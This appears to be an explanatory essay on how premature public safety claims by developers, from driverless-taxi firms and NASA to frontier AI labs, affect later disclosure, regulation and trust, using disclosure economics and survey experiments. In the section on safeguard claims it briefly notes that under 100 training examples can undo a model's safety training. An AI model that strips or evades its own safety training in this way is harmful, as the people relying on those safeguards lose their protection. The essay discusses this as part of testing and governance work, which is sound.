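# How Premature Safety Claims by Developers Affect Later Safety Governance

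## What makes a safety claim premature

Developers of new technologies usually make public statements about safety before anyone has much experience with the product. Some have good evidence for these statements, but others make them before they have it. Such premature claims may do harm that has little to do with the product's defects, by changing what the developer is willing to admit later, what rules it faces, and how much people trust it after something goes wrong.

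Cruise (2023), General Motors' driverless-taxi company, announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. Claims Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024) reports that a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged the victim 20 feet, and that Cruise halted operations across the country. Whether the claim was premature depends on what evidence Cruise had when it published the claim. The crash alone does not settle the question, because even a very safe fleet has some bad crashes, and a company with no evidence can be lucky for years.

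### Terms

A *safety claim* is a public statement by a developer about how safe its product is or how well it manages the risk. Some claims are much stronger than others. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) separates descriptive results from normative conclusions. A developer that says "Our model refused 94% of the harmful prompts in this test" is describing a result. It would need much more support than that figure to conclude "Our model is safe enough to release."

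A *premature claim* is a safety claim stronger than the evidence its maker had when making it, whether or not the product later failed. American advertising law applies much the same idea. Under its 1984 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Evidence found later does not excuse a firm that had none at the time, even if the claim proves true. How much evidence a firm needs depends on factors such as the product, the consequences of a false claim and the cost of getting the evidence. A firm that advertises "tests prove" must have the tests.

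*Candid disclosure* means telling regulators or the public about unfavourable safety evidence promptly, completely and without being forced to. *Safety governance* means the laws, regulators, courts, company rules and outside reviewers that together determine how a product's risks are handled.

### Four kinds of claim, and what each needs

The simplest assurance is that the product cannot do the harm. An AI company might say that its model cannot give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) classes this as an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The evidence for inability has to come from people who tried hard to make the product do the harm and failed. AI developers usually summarise such attempts in a system card, the document they publish with a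 model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, an outsider checking the summary needs the test protocol, the scope of the test set, and the level of help that would have counted as dangerous, with the reasons for choosing that level.

Inability claims also become outdated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and some behaviour appears only under conditions close to real use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that if capabilities keep growing, systems will eventually cross dangerous thresholds and inability arguments will stop being the main support for safety. Developers must then argue that a system will not cause harm despite having the dangerous ability.

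Clymer and colleagues break a claim about safeguards into two steps. The developer restricts the system, and neither the users nor the system itself can get around the restriction. Most problems arise with the second step. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) explains that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model, so a good test result is a prediction about the untried inputs, made without knowing how the errors are distributed. The paper also cites work in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. A claim that safeguards hold therefore needs results from skilled attackers who had ample time to test the version the company intends to release. A high refusal rate on a standard list of prompts shows only that the model refused most of those prompts.

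Companies also say that they are watching for the harm. To support this, they need to show what they count as an incident, what share of incidents they catch, and how long a report takes to reach someone who can act on it. Lee and colleagues treat data from real operation as a separate family of evidence, and want developers to keep using it to update the safety case as the system changes. An empty incident log is useful evidence only if the developer has checked that incidents would have been recorded, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many the monitors found. Even with good evidence that its monitoring works, a developer that relies on it accepts that some of the harm may happen before anyone notices.

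Finally, a company may say that it will stop if the danger appears. This is a promise about future conduct, so no test of the product can establish it. Useful evidence would be that the company has fixed a trigger in advance, given someone the authority to act on it, and let an outsider see whether it has been reached. The best evidence is that the company has stopped before, to its own disadvantage.

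Anthropic's experience shows how hard that evidence is to get. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it released version 3.0. Semafor reported that more flexible responses had replaced the binary trigger, and that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were moving ahead quickly. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.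 The change does not prove that the original promise was premature, since Anthropic may have fully intended to keep it. But the promise depended on how rivals would behave, which Anthropic could not test beforehand.

### How little a clean record proves

The most common evidence for a safety claim is that nothing bad has happened yet. If the harm occurs with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula (for *n* above 30) to surgeons reporting series of operations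 with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only rates above about 3%, and 3% would be a high rate for a complication as serious as a severed bile duct.

A fleet of driverless cars might cover 5 million miles without killing anyone. The upper bound on its death rate would then be 3 divided by 5 million, or 60 deaths per 100 million miles. For human drivers, the federal road safety agency estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 the year before, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), and projected 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The fleet's record is therefore compatible with a death rate more than fifty times the human one. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would complete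 5 million miles without a death about 95% of the time, and a fleet ten times as deadly would do so 58% of the time. Cruise's announcement was based on 1 million miles, for which the upper bound is 300 deaths per 100 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers, whose death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

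The position is quite different for less serious events, because they are so much more common:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a rate no higher, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.10 | about 270 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | about 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | about 1.6 million |

The death rate is NHTSA's for 2025, the other two rates are Kalra and Paddock's, and the mileages follow from the 3/*n* rule. A real fleet will have some crashes, so it will need more miles than the table shows, but the gap between the rows remains. Five million miles may be ample evidence for a claim about minor crashes but very little evidence for one about deaths.

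Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant (Waymo, 2026). Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over that distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time, and Waymo did not claim that this difference was significant. It had left the Atlanta comparison out of an earlier analysis, saying it did not yet have enough miles there. Its total across five cities has since passed 270 million miles, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injury. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the record does not automatically apply to other places.

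The 3/*n* rule assumes that future trials will resemble past ones and that the developer has counted the right events. Neither assumption held for the Space Shuttle. After Challenger was lost in 1986, on the programme's twenty-fifth flight, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 earlier safe returns give an upper bound of about 12% on the risk per flight. If the engineers' figure was right, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was nearly 80%. To support the managers' figure from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

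The record was not clean either. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and officials took the safe returns as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman pointed out that the seals were not designed to erode, so each eroded seal was a warning. He also reported that inspectors kept finding cracked turbine blades in the main engines, but NASA could say that no engine had failed because it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure.

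A long record of successful operation can also discourage people from looking for hazards. Britain's Ministry of Defence spent four years and over £400,000 on a safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft. The official review that followed the loss of a Nimrod in September 2006, quoted in the London Review of Books, found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, later said in a speech at the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference that the safety case missed obvious risks and that a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm.

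### Three suspected effects and two traps

A premature safety claim may make a developer less candid, because a developer that has told everyone its product is safe has more to lose by reporting that it may not be. A confident claim may also contribute to regulatory pre-emption by industry, in which companies avoid or soften public rules by promising, or appearing, to manage the risk voluntarily. However, lawmakers who feel misled could respond with stricter rules than they would otherwise have passed. Trust may also fall further after a failure if the developer had vouched for the product beforehand.

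All three are easy to confuse with the effects of the failure itself. A serious accident brings investigations, lawsuits and lost customers even to a company that made no safety claims. The relevant comparison is with a developer that had the same accident but had made a more modest claim or none, and such cases are rare in the historical record.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether a safety claim was premature. After a product fails, the early warnings seem stronger than they did at the time and the old assurances seem reckless. A lucky guess, meanwhile, looks like a well-founded claim if the product proves safe. The remedy, which is built into the FTC's rule, is to date the evidence and judge the claim only against what its maker had at the time. This takes a lot of work, and for many products it is possible only because a court or legislature forced the release of internal documents.

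The other trap is selection bias. People remember the assurances that preceded disasters and forget the ones that proved correct, including those that were correct by luck. FTC cases are also likely to be skewed, because under the agency's policy a complaint is often inappropriate when later evidence proves a claim true. Premature claims that happened to be correct will therefore tend to be missing. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) describes a similar gap in a well-known European Environment Agency collection of case studies, whose first volume contained only hazards that governments had ignored for too long. The editors had invited industry to send in examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

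Hansen and Tickner then gathered 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four as cases where governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. About a third of the 88 were real risks. In another third, the science was still unsettled, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. The count is low partly because their definition excluded alarms that never led to regulation. They were also counting warnings that proved wrong, so learning how often safety claims prove wrong would require a similar list of those claims, gathered without regard to how each product turned out.

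No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these problems. Theorists can work out the conditions under which an early claim would make later honesty damaging to a developer, but not how common those conditions are. Experimenters can hold the failure fixed and vary only the claim, which historical cases don't allow, but their subjects are usually volunteers reading about an invented company. Histories of particular products cover real firms and real documents, often with dates, but researchers mostly choose products because something went wrong. Comparisons over time and across technologies can include products that did not fail, but the cases differ in many other ways. Audits of AI developers can measure how far current claims go beyond the published evidence, well before anyone knows the consequences. Courts can compel a company to disclose what it knew and when, but they seldom hear about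 a claim until somebody alleges harm.

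## Why an early claim could make later honesty costly: the theory

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers who know their product's faults will reveal them voluntarily. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. Any seller with apples therefore does best by giving the true number.

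Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a buyer or regulator. The buyer or regulator assumes that anything withheld is bad news, so the interested party does best to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose there are five firms, whose products are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers, and each firm can prove its product's value for free. If all five stay silent, buyers will pay the average, 60. The firms at 100 and 80 can get more by revealing their value, so they do. The average of the rest is now 40, so the firm at 60 reveals its value too. The average then falls to 30, the firm at 40 follows, and only the firm at 20 has nothing to gain by revealing its value.

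### Why suspicion is not enough for new technologies

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions behind this result. Among other things, sellers must know the quality of their own products, disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence. All of these are less likely to hold for new technologies.

The developer of a new product may not know how safe it is. Suppose that half the firms in the example have not tested their products, and that buyers cannot tell an untested product from one that did badly. Untested products are worth 60 on average. Firms that know their products are worth 40 or 20 can now stay silent and pass as untested, and buyers will pay about 51 for a product whose maker says nothing. A firm whose product is worth 20 can therefore sell it for more than twice its value by staying silent.

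Disclosure also has costs. If it costs 25 to prove quality, the firms at 100 and 80 still disclose, but the other three stay silent and unravelling stops. Disclosure can also hurt a firm by letting rivals learn from its failures. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, studied Phase 2 drug trials, which give an early indication of whether a drug works in patients. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its reporting rules in 2017, firms reported 85% of successful results within two years but only 60% of unsuccessful ones. Since they reported 68% of all results, about 85% of the missing ones must have been unsuccessful. An outsider who assumed that every missing result was unsuccessful would have been wrong about roughly one in seven of them.

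Publishing a good result can also set an awkward precedent. Dranove and Jin mention a model in which sellers with good figures withhold them, because publishing once might oblige them to publish again when the figures are worse. Firms may also be unsure what their audience wants to hear, which is the problem behind *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). For example, a report that an AI model refuses many risky requests might please a regulator but annoy customers.

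Milgrom showed that if buyers can absorb only some of a seller's data, the seller can report only the most favourable part. For example, a developer that runs 40 tests and publishes only the best ten results may report all ten truthfully. Buyers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Brendel's review of field and laboratory studies found that they systematically fail to treat silence as a sign of bad quality.

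Grossman's model rules out lying and covers only statements that somebody can check afterwards. His examples of statements that can't be checked include a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "Our product is safe" can't be checked either when nobody yet has the evidence to test it. Fully rational buyers would treat it as if the seller had said nothing. If buyers believe it instead, they stop being suspicious, and the pressure on the developer to disclose weakens before the developer has anything bad to report.

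### A worked example

A premature claim can also change whether a developer discloses a serious fault. Suppose a company finds one, and telling the public would cost it 100 in lost sales. If it hides the fault, there is a 0.7 chance that someone will expose it, which would cost 150. Hiding therefore has an expected cost of 105, so the company discloses the fault.

Now suppose the fault is the same, but the company had previously told everyone that the product was safe. It will look foolish or dishonest when the truth comes out, whoever reveals it, which adds 40 to the cost in both cases.

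| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier claim | 100 | 0.7 × 150 = 105 | Disclose |
| Claim adds 40 to both | 140 | 0.7 × 190 = 133 | Hide |
| Claim adds 40 to disclosure, 50 to exposure | 140 | 0.7 × 200 = 140 | No difference |
| Claim adds 40 to disclosure, 60 to exposure | 140 | 0.7 × 210 = 147 | Disclose |

The company now hides the fault because it is certain to pay the extra 40 if it discloses, but has only a 70% chance of paying it if it hides. The claim therefore adds 40 to the cost of disclosing and 28 to the expected cost of hiding. That difference of 12 outweighs the original advantage of disclosing, which was 5. With these figures, the company will hide the fault if the claim adds more than about 17 to both the cost of disclosing and the cost of being found out.

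The result depends on the gap between the penalty for correcting a claim and the penalty for concealing the problem. Severe punishment for having been wrong does not help if the company suffers it equally whether it corrects the claim or conceals the problem. The public or the courts could restore honesty by adding more than 50 to the penalty for exposure after concealment, or by treating corrections more gently, so that the claim added less than 33 to the penalty for disclosing. If exposure were certain, adding the same amount to both penalties would make no difference.

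Heavier penalties for concealment do not always increase disclosure, however. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must compensate buyers if an investigator finds that it withheld information. The damages are a multiple of the amount that buyers overpaid. As long as the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment, the seller profits on average from staying silent whenever silence brings a higher price than disclosure would. Buyers expect compensation if they have been misled, so they will pay more for a product whose seller says nothing. Higher damages raise the price a silent seller can get, and therefore lead to less disclosure.

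The effect in Dye's model can be modest. Solving his equation for a seller that has information half the time shows that it withholds about 39% of what it learns if it owes no damages, and about 44% if expected damages equal half the overpayment. A fine paid to the government would not raise the price as damages do, because buyers would not receive it.

### Escalation of commitment

The worked example treats the company as a single decision-maker who knows the odds. In a real company, the executive who has to approve a correction may also have approved the original claim. People often put more money and effort into a failing course of action when they chose it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Carrying on lets them put off admitting a mistake and keep some hope that the decision will turn out to have been right.

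Making the claim public adds to the pressure. Sales staff repeat it to customers, and managers set launch dates that depend on it. When bad test results arrive, executives may demand much stronger evidence to withdraw the claim than they needed to make it. Employees who see this may stop reporting problems. Senior managers can then sincerely believe a claim their engineers doubt, much as NASA's managers thought the Shuttle was far safer than its engineers did.

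Wishful thinking about exposure also makes executives underestimate the cost of concealment. An executive who puts the chance of exposure at 0.6 instead of 0.7 will estimate the cost of hiding at 90 and prefer it to disclosure, even if the company has never made a claim. If a claim adds 40 to the cost of disclosing, it would have to add more than 83 to the cost of exposure, rather than more than 50, for this executive to prefer disclosure.

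Some persistence is sensible, because many new products have early faults that further work can fix. But a manager may lose a promotion by admitting an error, even when the admission is best for the company. One partial remedy is to let somebody who had no part in the original claim decide whether to persist.

### Half-truths and uncorrected statements

In American securities law, a company is often safer saying nothing than telling investors half of what it knows. Under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, a company must not omit an important fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule, although a half-truth can. So a carmaker that has never discussed its braking software may have no duty under that part to disclose a failed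 test, but if it has told investors about the tests the software passed, leaving out the failed one could be fraud.

Many courts also recognise a duty to correct a statement when a company learns that it was false when made. They are more divided on whether companies must correct statements that were true when made but have since become misleading. A premature claim may be hard to assign to either category, because the company may not have known whether it was true.

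The threat of liability gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say, and it makes concealment after a claim more expensive. But corrections carry legal risk too, because potential plaintiffs can learn from them that the earlier statement was wrong and perhaps work out when the company knew. A cautious lawyer might recommend a very narrow correction, or more tests before the company says anything.

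Cahoy (2007), in *Medical Product Information Incentives and the Transparency Paradox*, argues that a company that must publish all its findings may run fewer voluntary trials, because each negative finding about a drug or medical device exposes its manufacturer to claims from injured patients. American courts already limit the use of a defendant's later safety improvements as evidence of fault, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Cahoy proposes a narrow version of this protection for companies that disclose promptly. In the worked example, that would reduce the cost of correcting without reducing the cost of concealing. Statutes that punish false AI safety statements instead raise the cost of making them.

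### Promises that keep regulation away

A safety claim can be worth making even if it wins no customers, because it may persuade the public that regulation is unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how an industry can pre-empt regulation in this way. Campaigning for a new rule takes time and money, so an industry can voluntarily do just enough to make the campaign no longer worthwhile.

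Suppose a new rule would be worth 60 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 20, so a successful campaign would leave the public 40 better off. If the industry voluntarily provides safety measures worth 40, the rule would add only 20, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The public therefore has no reason to campaign. The industry avoids the remaining regulation, and the public is no worse off than if it had campaigned and won.

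Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for their model in American data on toxic chemicals. Where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by growth in conservation group membership, firms reduced their toxic releases. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, likewise describes self-regulation as a way for industries to show legislators that they can police themselves. But firms can have other motives. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, says that cutting pollution may also cut costs, so a voluntary programme does not by itself prove that a firm was trying to keep regulators away.

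In the toxic chemicals case, the firms did reduce their releases. The outcome is much worse if the public cannot check what the industry's measures are worth. Suppose people believe the measures are worth 40 when they are worth only 10. They still decide not to campaign, and end up 30 worse off than if they had. Premature claims could do the most damage to safety governance in this situation, because a confident statement may cost far less than the measures it describes.

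A company that has avoided regulation this way has another reason to hide bad news, because the news might bring the rule back. Other firms in the industry would suffer too, so they may discourage anyone from speaking. Dranove and Jin give a similar explanation for why cigarette manufacturers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm. Disclosure could reduce demand for all cigarettes, so even the makers of less harmful ones had reason to keep quiet.

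The threat of a harsher rule after exposure should deter some companies, but not all. If the original rule would cost a company 50 and the harsher one 80, a false assurance still pays if the company thinks the chance of exposure is below 62.5%.

### Why lost trust is hard to win back

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Accidents and lies are specific events that people notice, whereas a year of safe operation rarely makes the news. People also give bad events more weight and tend to find the sources of bad news more credible. Distrust can last because people who distrust a company may avoid dealing with it and interpret its later actions in the worst light.

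If Slovic is right, a company that expects to last can expect to lose more trust from premature claims than it gains. Suppose a claim that holds up earns one point of trust and a claim that collapses loses ten. The company should then make a claim only if it is more than about 91% sure the claim will hold up. A start-up that needs investors this month may reason differently, because it benefits from the claim immediately and may go out of business before the claim collapses.

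Surveys support the asymmetry, with some limits. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones did. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys about the nuclear power industry and the food supply, found that both the type of news and people's existing trust mattered. A company with a good reputation may therefore survive a failure that would ruin a less trusted one.

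None of this shows that a safety claim makes the loss of trust worse, a question that researchers have tested in experiments.

When a company corrects its own claim, the correction is bad news, so the asymmetry applies to it too. If people punish an honest correction as severely as a lie that a journalist uncovers, companies have a reason to hide their mistakes and hope they aren't caught. Giving some credit to companies that come forward before they are exposed would encourage honesty.

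### How a claim can make its maker more careful

There is also a good theoretical case for public safety claims. A company that has made one has more to lose if its product turns out to be dangerous, which may lead it to make the product safer.

The clearest case is a claim backed by a promise to pay if it proves wrong. Grossman considered products whose quality is too expensive to describe or verify but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. If the seller of such a product offers a warranty that pays $1,000 for each breakdown, the warranty costs it $10 per unit when one unit in 100 breaks down and $200 when one in five does. A seller that is too optimistic about its product therefore pays for its own mistake, and a buyer with full compensation hardly needs to know the true breakdown rate. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more often, and pointed out that people can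 buy health insurance but usually not from their doctor.

Most safety claims come with no such payment, but a precise claim can still bind the company that makes it, because outsiders can check it. Journalists and regulators can count injuries to test a promise of no more than one serious injury per 10 million miles, but they have no way to test "Safety is our top priority." In the worked example, the company hid the fault after a claim that added 40 to both costs. If the same claim attracted enough scrutiny to raise the chance of exposure from 70% to 75%, hiding would cost 142.5 and disclosure 140, so the company would again disclose the fault.

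An early claim can also encourage spending on safety, even though it makes the company less candid about faults it finds later. Without the claim, the company would disclose the fault, at a cost of 100. After the claim, it would hide the fault, at a cost of 133. Suppose it could spend 12 during development to cut the chance of such a fault from 30% to 20%. Without the claim, this would save only 10 on average, so the company would not spend the money. With the claim, it would save 13.3 on average, so it would.

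Dye found the same combination when he let the seller in his model improve the product before selling it. Higher damages for concealment still reduced disclosure, but they also led the seller to invest more in the product, because a better product is less likely to produce bad news the seller would want to withhold. Whether the public gains overall depends on how much harm the extra investment prevents and how much the missing information would have prevented.

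A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Dranove and Jin discuss models in which a duty to publish findings leads sellers to collect less information, and suggest that a drug company might respond by limiting its studies of side effects. A company that has already promised safety has even more reason to do this, since an unfavourable result would harm it more. Regulators can prevent this by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results.

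## What controlled experiments show

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a confident claim makes later bad news more damaging. Two randomly chosen groups received different claims, followed by the same bad news. The experiment took place in November 2020, when few people knew how effective the Covid-19 vaccines were.

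### The same bad news after two different claims

The researchers recruited 328 adults in Britain through an online panel and asked them to imagine a government health representative announcing a new vaccine. One group read a confident announcement, in which the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective, said there was a very good chance it would work for them, and said the government would be able to lift its Covid restrictions. The other group read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, that there might be things about the vaccine nobody knew yet, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then imagined looking up the research a week later and learning that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective, according to the most reliable study.

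Participants rated their trust in the representative on a five-point scale, before and after the bad news. At first the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to get the vaccine. The bad news reduced trust in both groups, but more in the group that had read the confident announcement, whose trust ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the other group's. This gap is fairly small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the cautious announcement would be more trusting about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the announcement had made no difference.

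If the two groups were the same size, the published test statistics imply that trust fell about 1.6 times as far after the confident announcement as after the cautious one. By this rough estimate, a little over a third of the confident speaker's loss of trust came from the way the speaker made the claim, and the rest came from the bad news itself. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is compatible with a share anywhere from about 15% to about 54%.

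People's opinion of the vaccine fell less than their opinion of the representative. Those who had read the confident announcement rated the vaccine slightly less effective, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though everyone had just read the same figure of 40%. Their willingness to get the vaccine also fell further, but the final difference between the groups was only 0.20 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). Batteux and colleagues mention a similar result from an experiment on investment forecasts, in which people lost trust in forecasters who had hidden their uncertainty but did not pull out of the investment. A developer whose claim turns out to be wrong might therefore lose the public's trust without losing many customers, which would give it less reason to be careful next time.

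The cautious announcement was wrong too, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. The cautious speaker seems to have kept some credit for admitting that the estimate might change, although 40% is also closer to 50% than to 60% and may have been less of a surprise. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the cautious announcement differed in having a range, an explanation for the range and a weaker promise about restrictions, any of which could have helped.

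Participants also never learned what evidence the representative had, so they were judging a confident claim that turned out to be wrong, not necessarily a premature one. If the public generally reacts like this, a company that had good evidence and was unlucky will lose as much trust as a company that guessed. In theory, a company's decision to hide a fault depends on how much worse it is to be exposed than to come forward. The experiment can't measure that difference, because the bad news came from outside researchers and no participant saw the representative come forward.

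There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to developers. The experiment tested reactions to a disappointing vaccine, not a dangerous one. Participants already had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, rating it 2.1 out of 5 on average, and might have reacted differently to a company they admired. They also imagined a week passing in a few moments, whereas people who hear about a real failure months or years later may have forgotten the original claim, though journalists would probably remind them if the failure were serious enough.

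Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a commentary by two Canadian government researchers, reports that early caution also gave some protection when evidence changed about a hypothetical vaccine's side effects, which is closer to a safety claim. In one study cited by Batteux and colleagues, people who learned of a terrorist attack found intelligence forecasters more credible, and blamed them less, if the forecasters had admitted uncertainty. But in another, about geological forecasts, researchers found no difference between certain and uncertain forecasters after an unlikely event occurred.

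### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Caution did not hurt the speaker in the vaccine experiment, but it has hurt other speakers. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested the immediate effect of stating uncertainty on 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid needed hospital care. One group read only that, a second also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and a third was instead told that there was some uncertainty and that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated the figure and the people who had produced it on seven-point scales.

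| Addition to the message | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Vague statement of uncertainty | −0.26 | −0.12 |

These effects are all small, and the researchers could detect some of them only because the sample was large. A second experiment tested Covid death figures on 2,309 people in Britain. The vague statement again reduced trust in the figure, from 4.12 to 3.76, while the range had no significant effect. Neither wording significantly affected trust in the source, and neither experiment found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

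A developer that wants to be honest with little downside should therefore give a range, though the range may not protect it much when bad news arrives. In the second experiment, people who saw the range considered the figure no more uncertain than people who saw a single number, so readers may barely notice a range. The cautious vaccine announcement included an explanation as well as a range, and Batteux and colleagues recommend testing the two separately.

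Together, the two sets of results give a rough idea of when caution is worthwhile. In the 12-country experiment, the vague statement reduced trust in the source by 0.09 standard deviations. In the vaccine experiment, the cautious speaker was trusted more after bad news, by 0.34 standard deviations. If both figures applied to the same speaker, caution would preserve more trust on average whenever the chance of bad news was above about 21%. This is only an illustration, because the experiments used different messages and people, but many developers of new technologies should probably expect a higher than 21% chance of having to revise an early claim.

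How admitting uncertainty affects trust also depends on the kind of uncertainty and who admits it. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which students read news stories about cancer research and rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists mentioned the limits of their work. When researchers repeated the experiment with people in shopping malls, the journalists gained credibility but the scientists did not. In a German experiment, a scientist lost trust after saying that an estimate of how many people get long Covid was "of limited significance", perhaps because this came close to dismissing the result. Disagreement between experts often reduces trust as well.

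In one of the experiments in their commentary, people read about the risk of side effects from an acne medicine and found the messenger less credible when the risk was given as a range instead of a single figure. A fairly narrow range did not harm a local doctor's credibility, but it did harm a pharmaceutical company's. Developers may therefore lose credibility by being cautious, even though the government representative did not. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people may see uncertainty as honesty in a politician and incompetence in a doctor. If they see it as a bad sign in a company, the company has a motive to make a premature claim even when its managers know that caution would serve it better after a failure.

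Speakers can sometimes limit the damage to their credibility by telling people in advance that advice may change. In an experiment by Gretton and others, changes in official advice about Covid damaged experts' credibility less when people had first read that such changes were to be expected and were a sign of scientific progress. But in a Spanish experiment about an imaginary flu outbreak, uncertain messages reduced trust in the health ministry even when they added that knowledge of health risks is never perfect.

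### When a safety product causes the harm

People seem to be especially angry when something meant to protect them harms them instead. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff call this betrayal. In experiments they published in 2003, people wanted harsher punishment for a harmful act when it broke a duty or promise to protect than when someone without such a duty did the same thing. Because only the duty or promise differed, this is close to the question of whether a safety claim makes a failure worse.

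The same reaction affects which products people choose. Suppose one air bag leaves a driver with a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. Another reduces this to 1% but adds a 0.01% chance that the bag itself will kill the driver. The second is nearly twice as safe, yet many people given choices of this kind prefer the first. ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* explains that people feel betrayed when they learn that a safety product carries its own risk, and that this feeling interferes with comparing the risks.

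In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) ran five more studies to find out what weakens the effect. More people chose the safer product when the betrayal was a failure to act instead of a harmful action, when the researchers added positive images or showed the risks visually, and when participants were choosing for someone else. If the first result carries over to automated vehicles, a car that fails to brake for an obstacle will provoke less anger than one that swerves into it.

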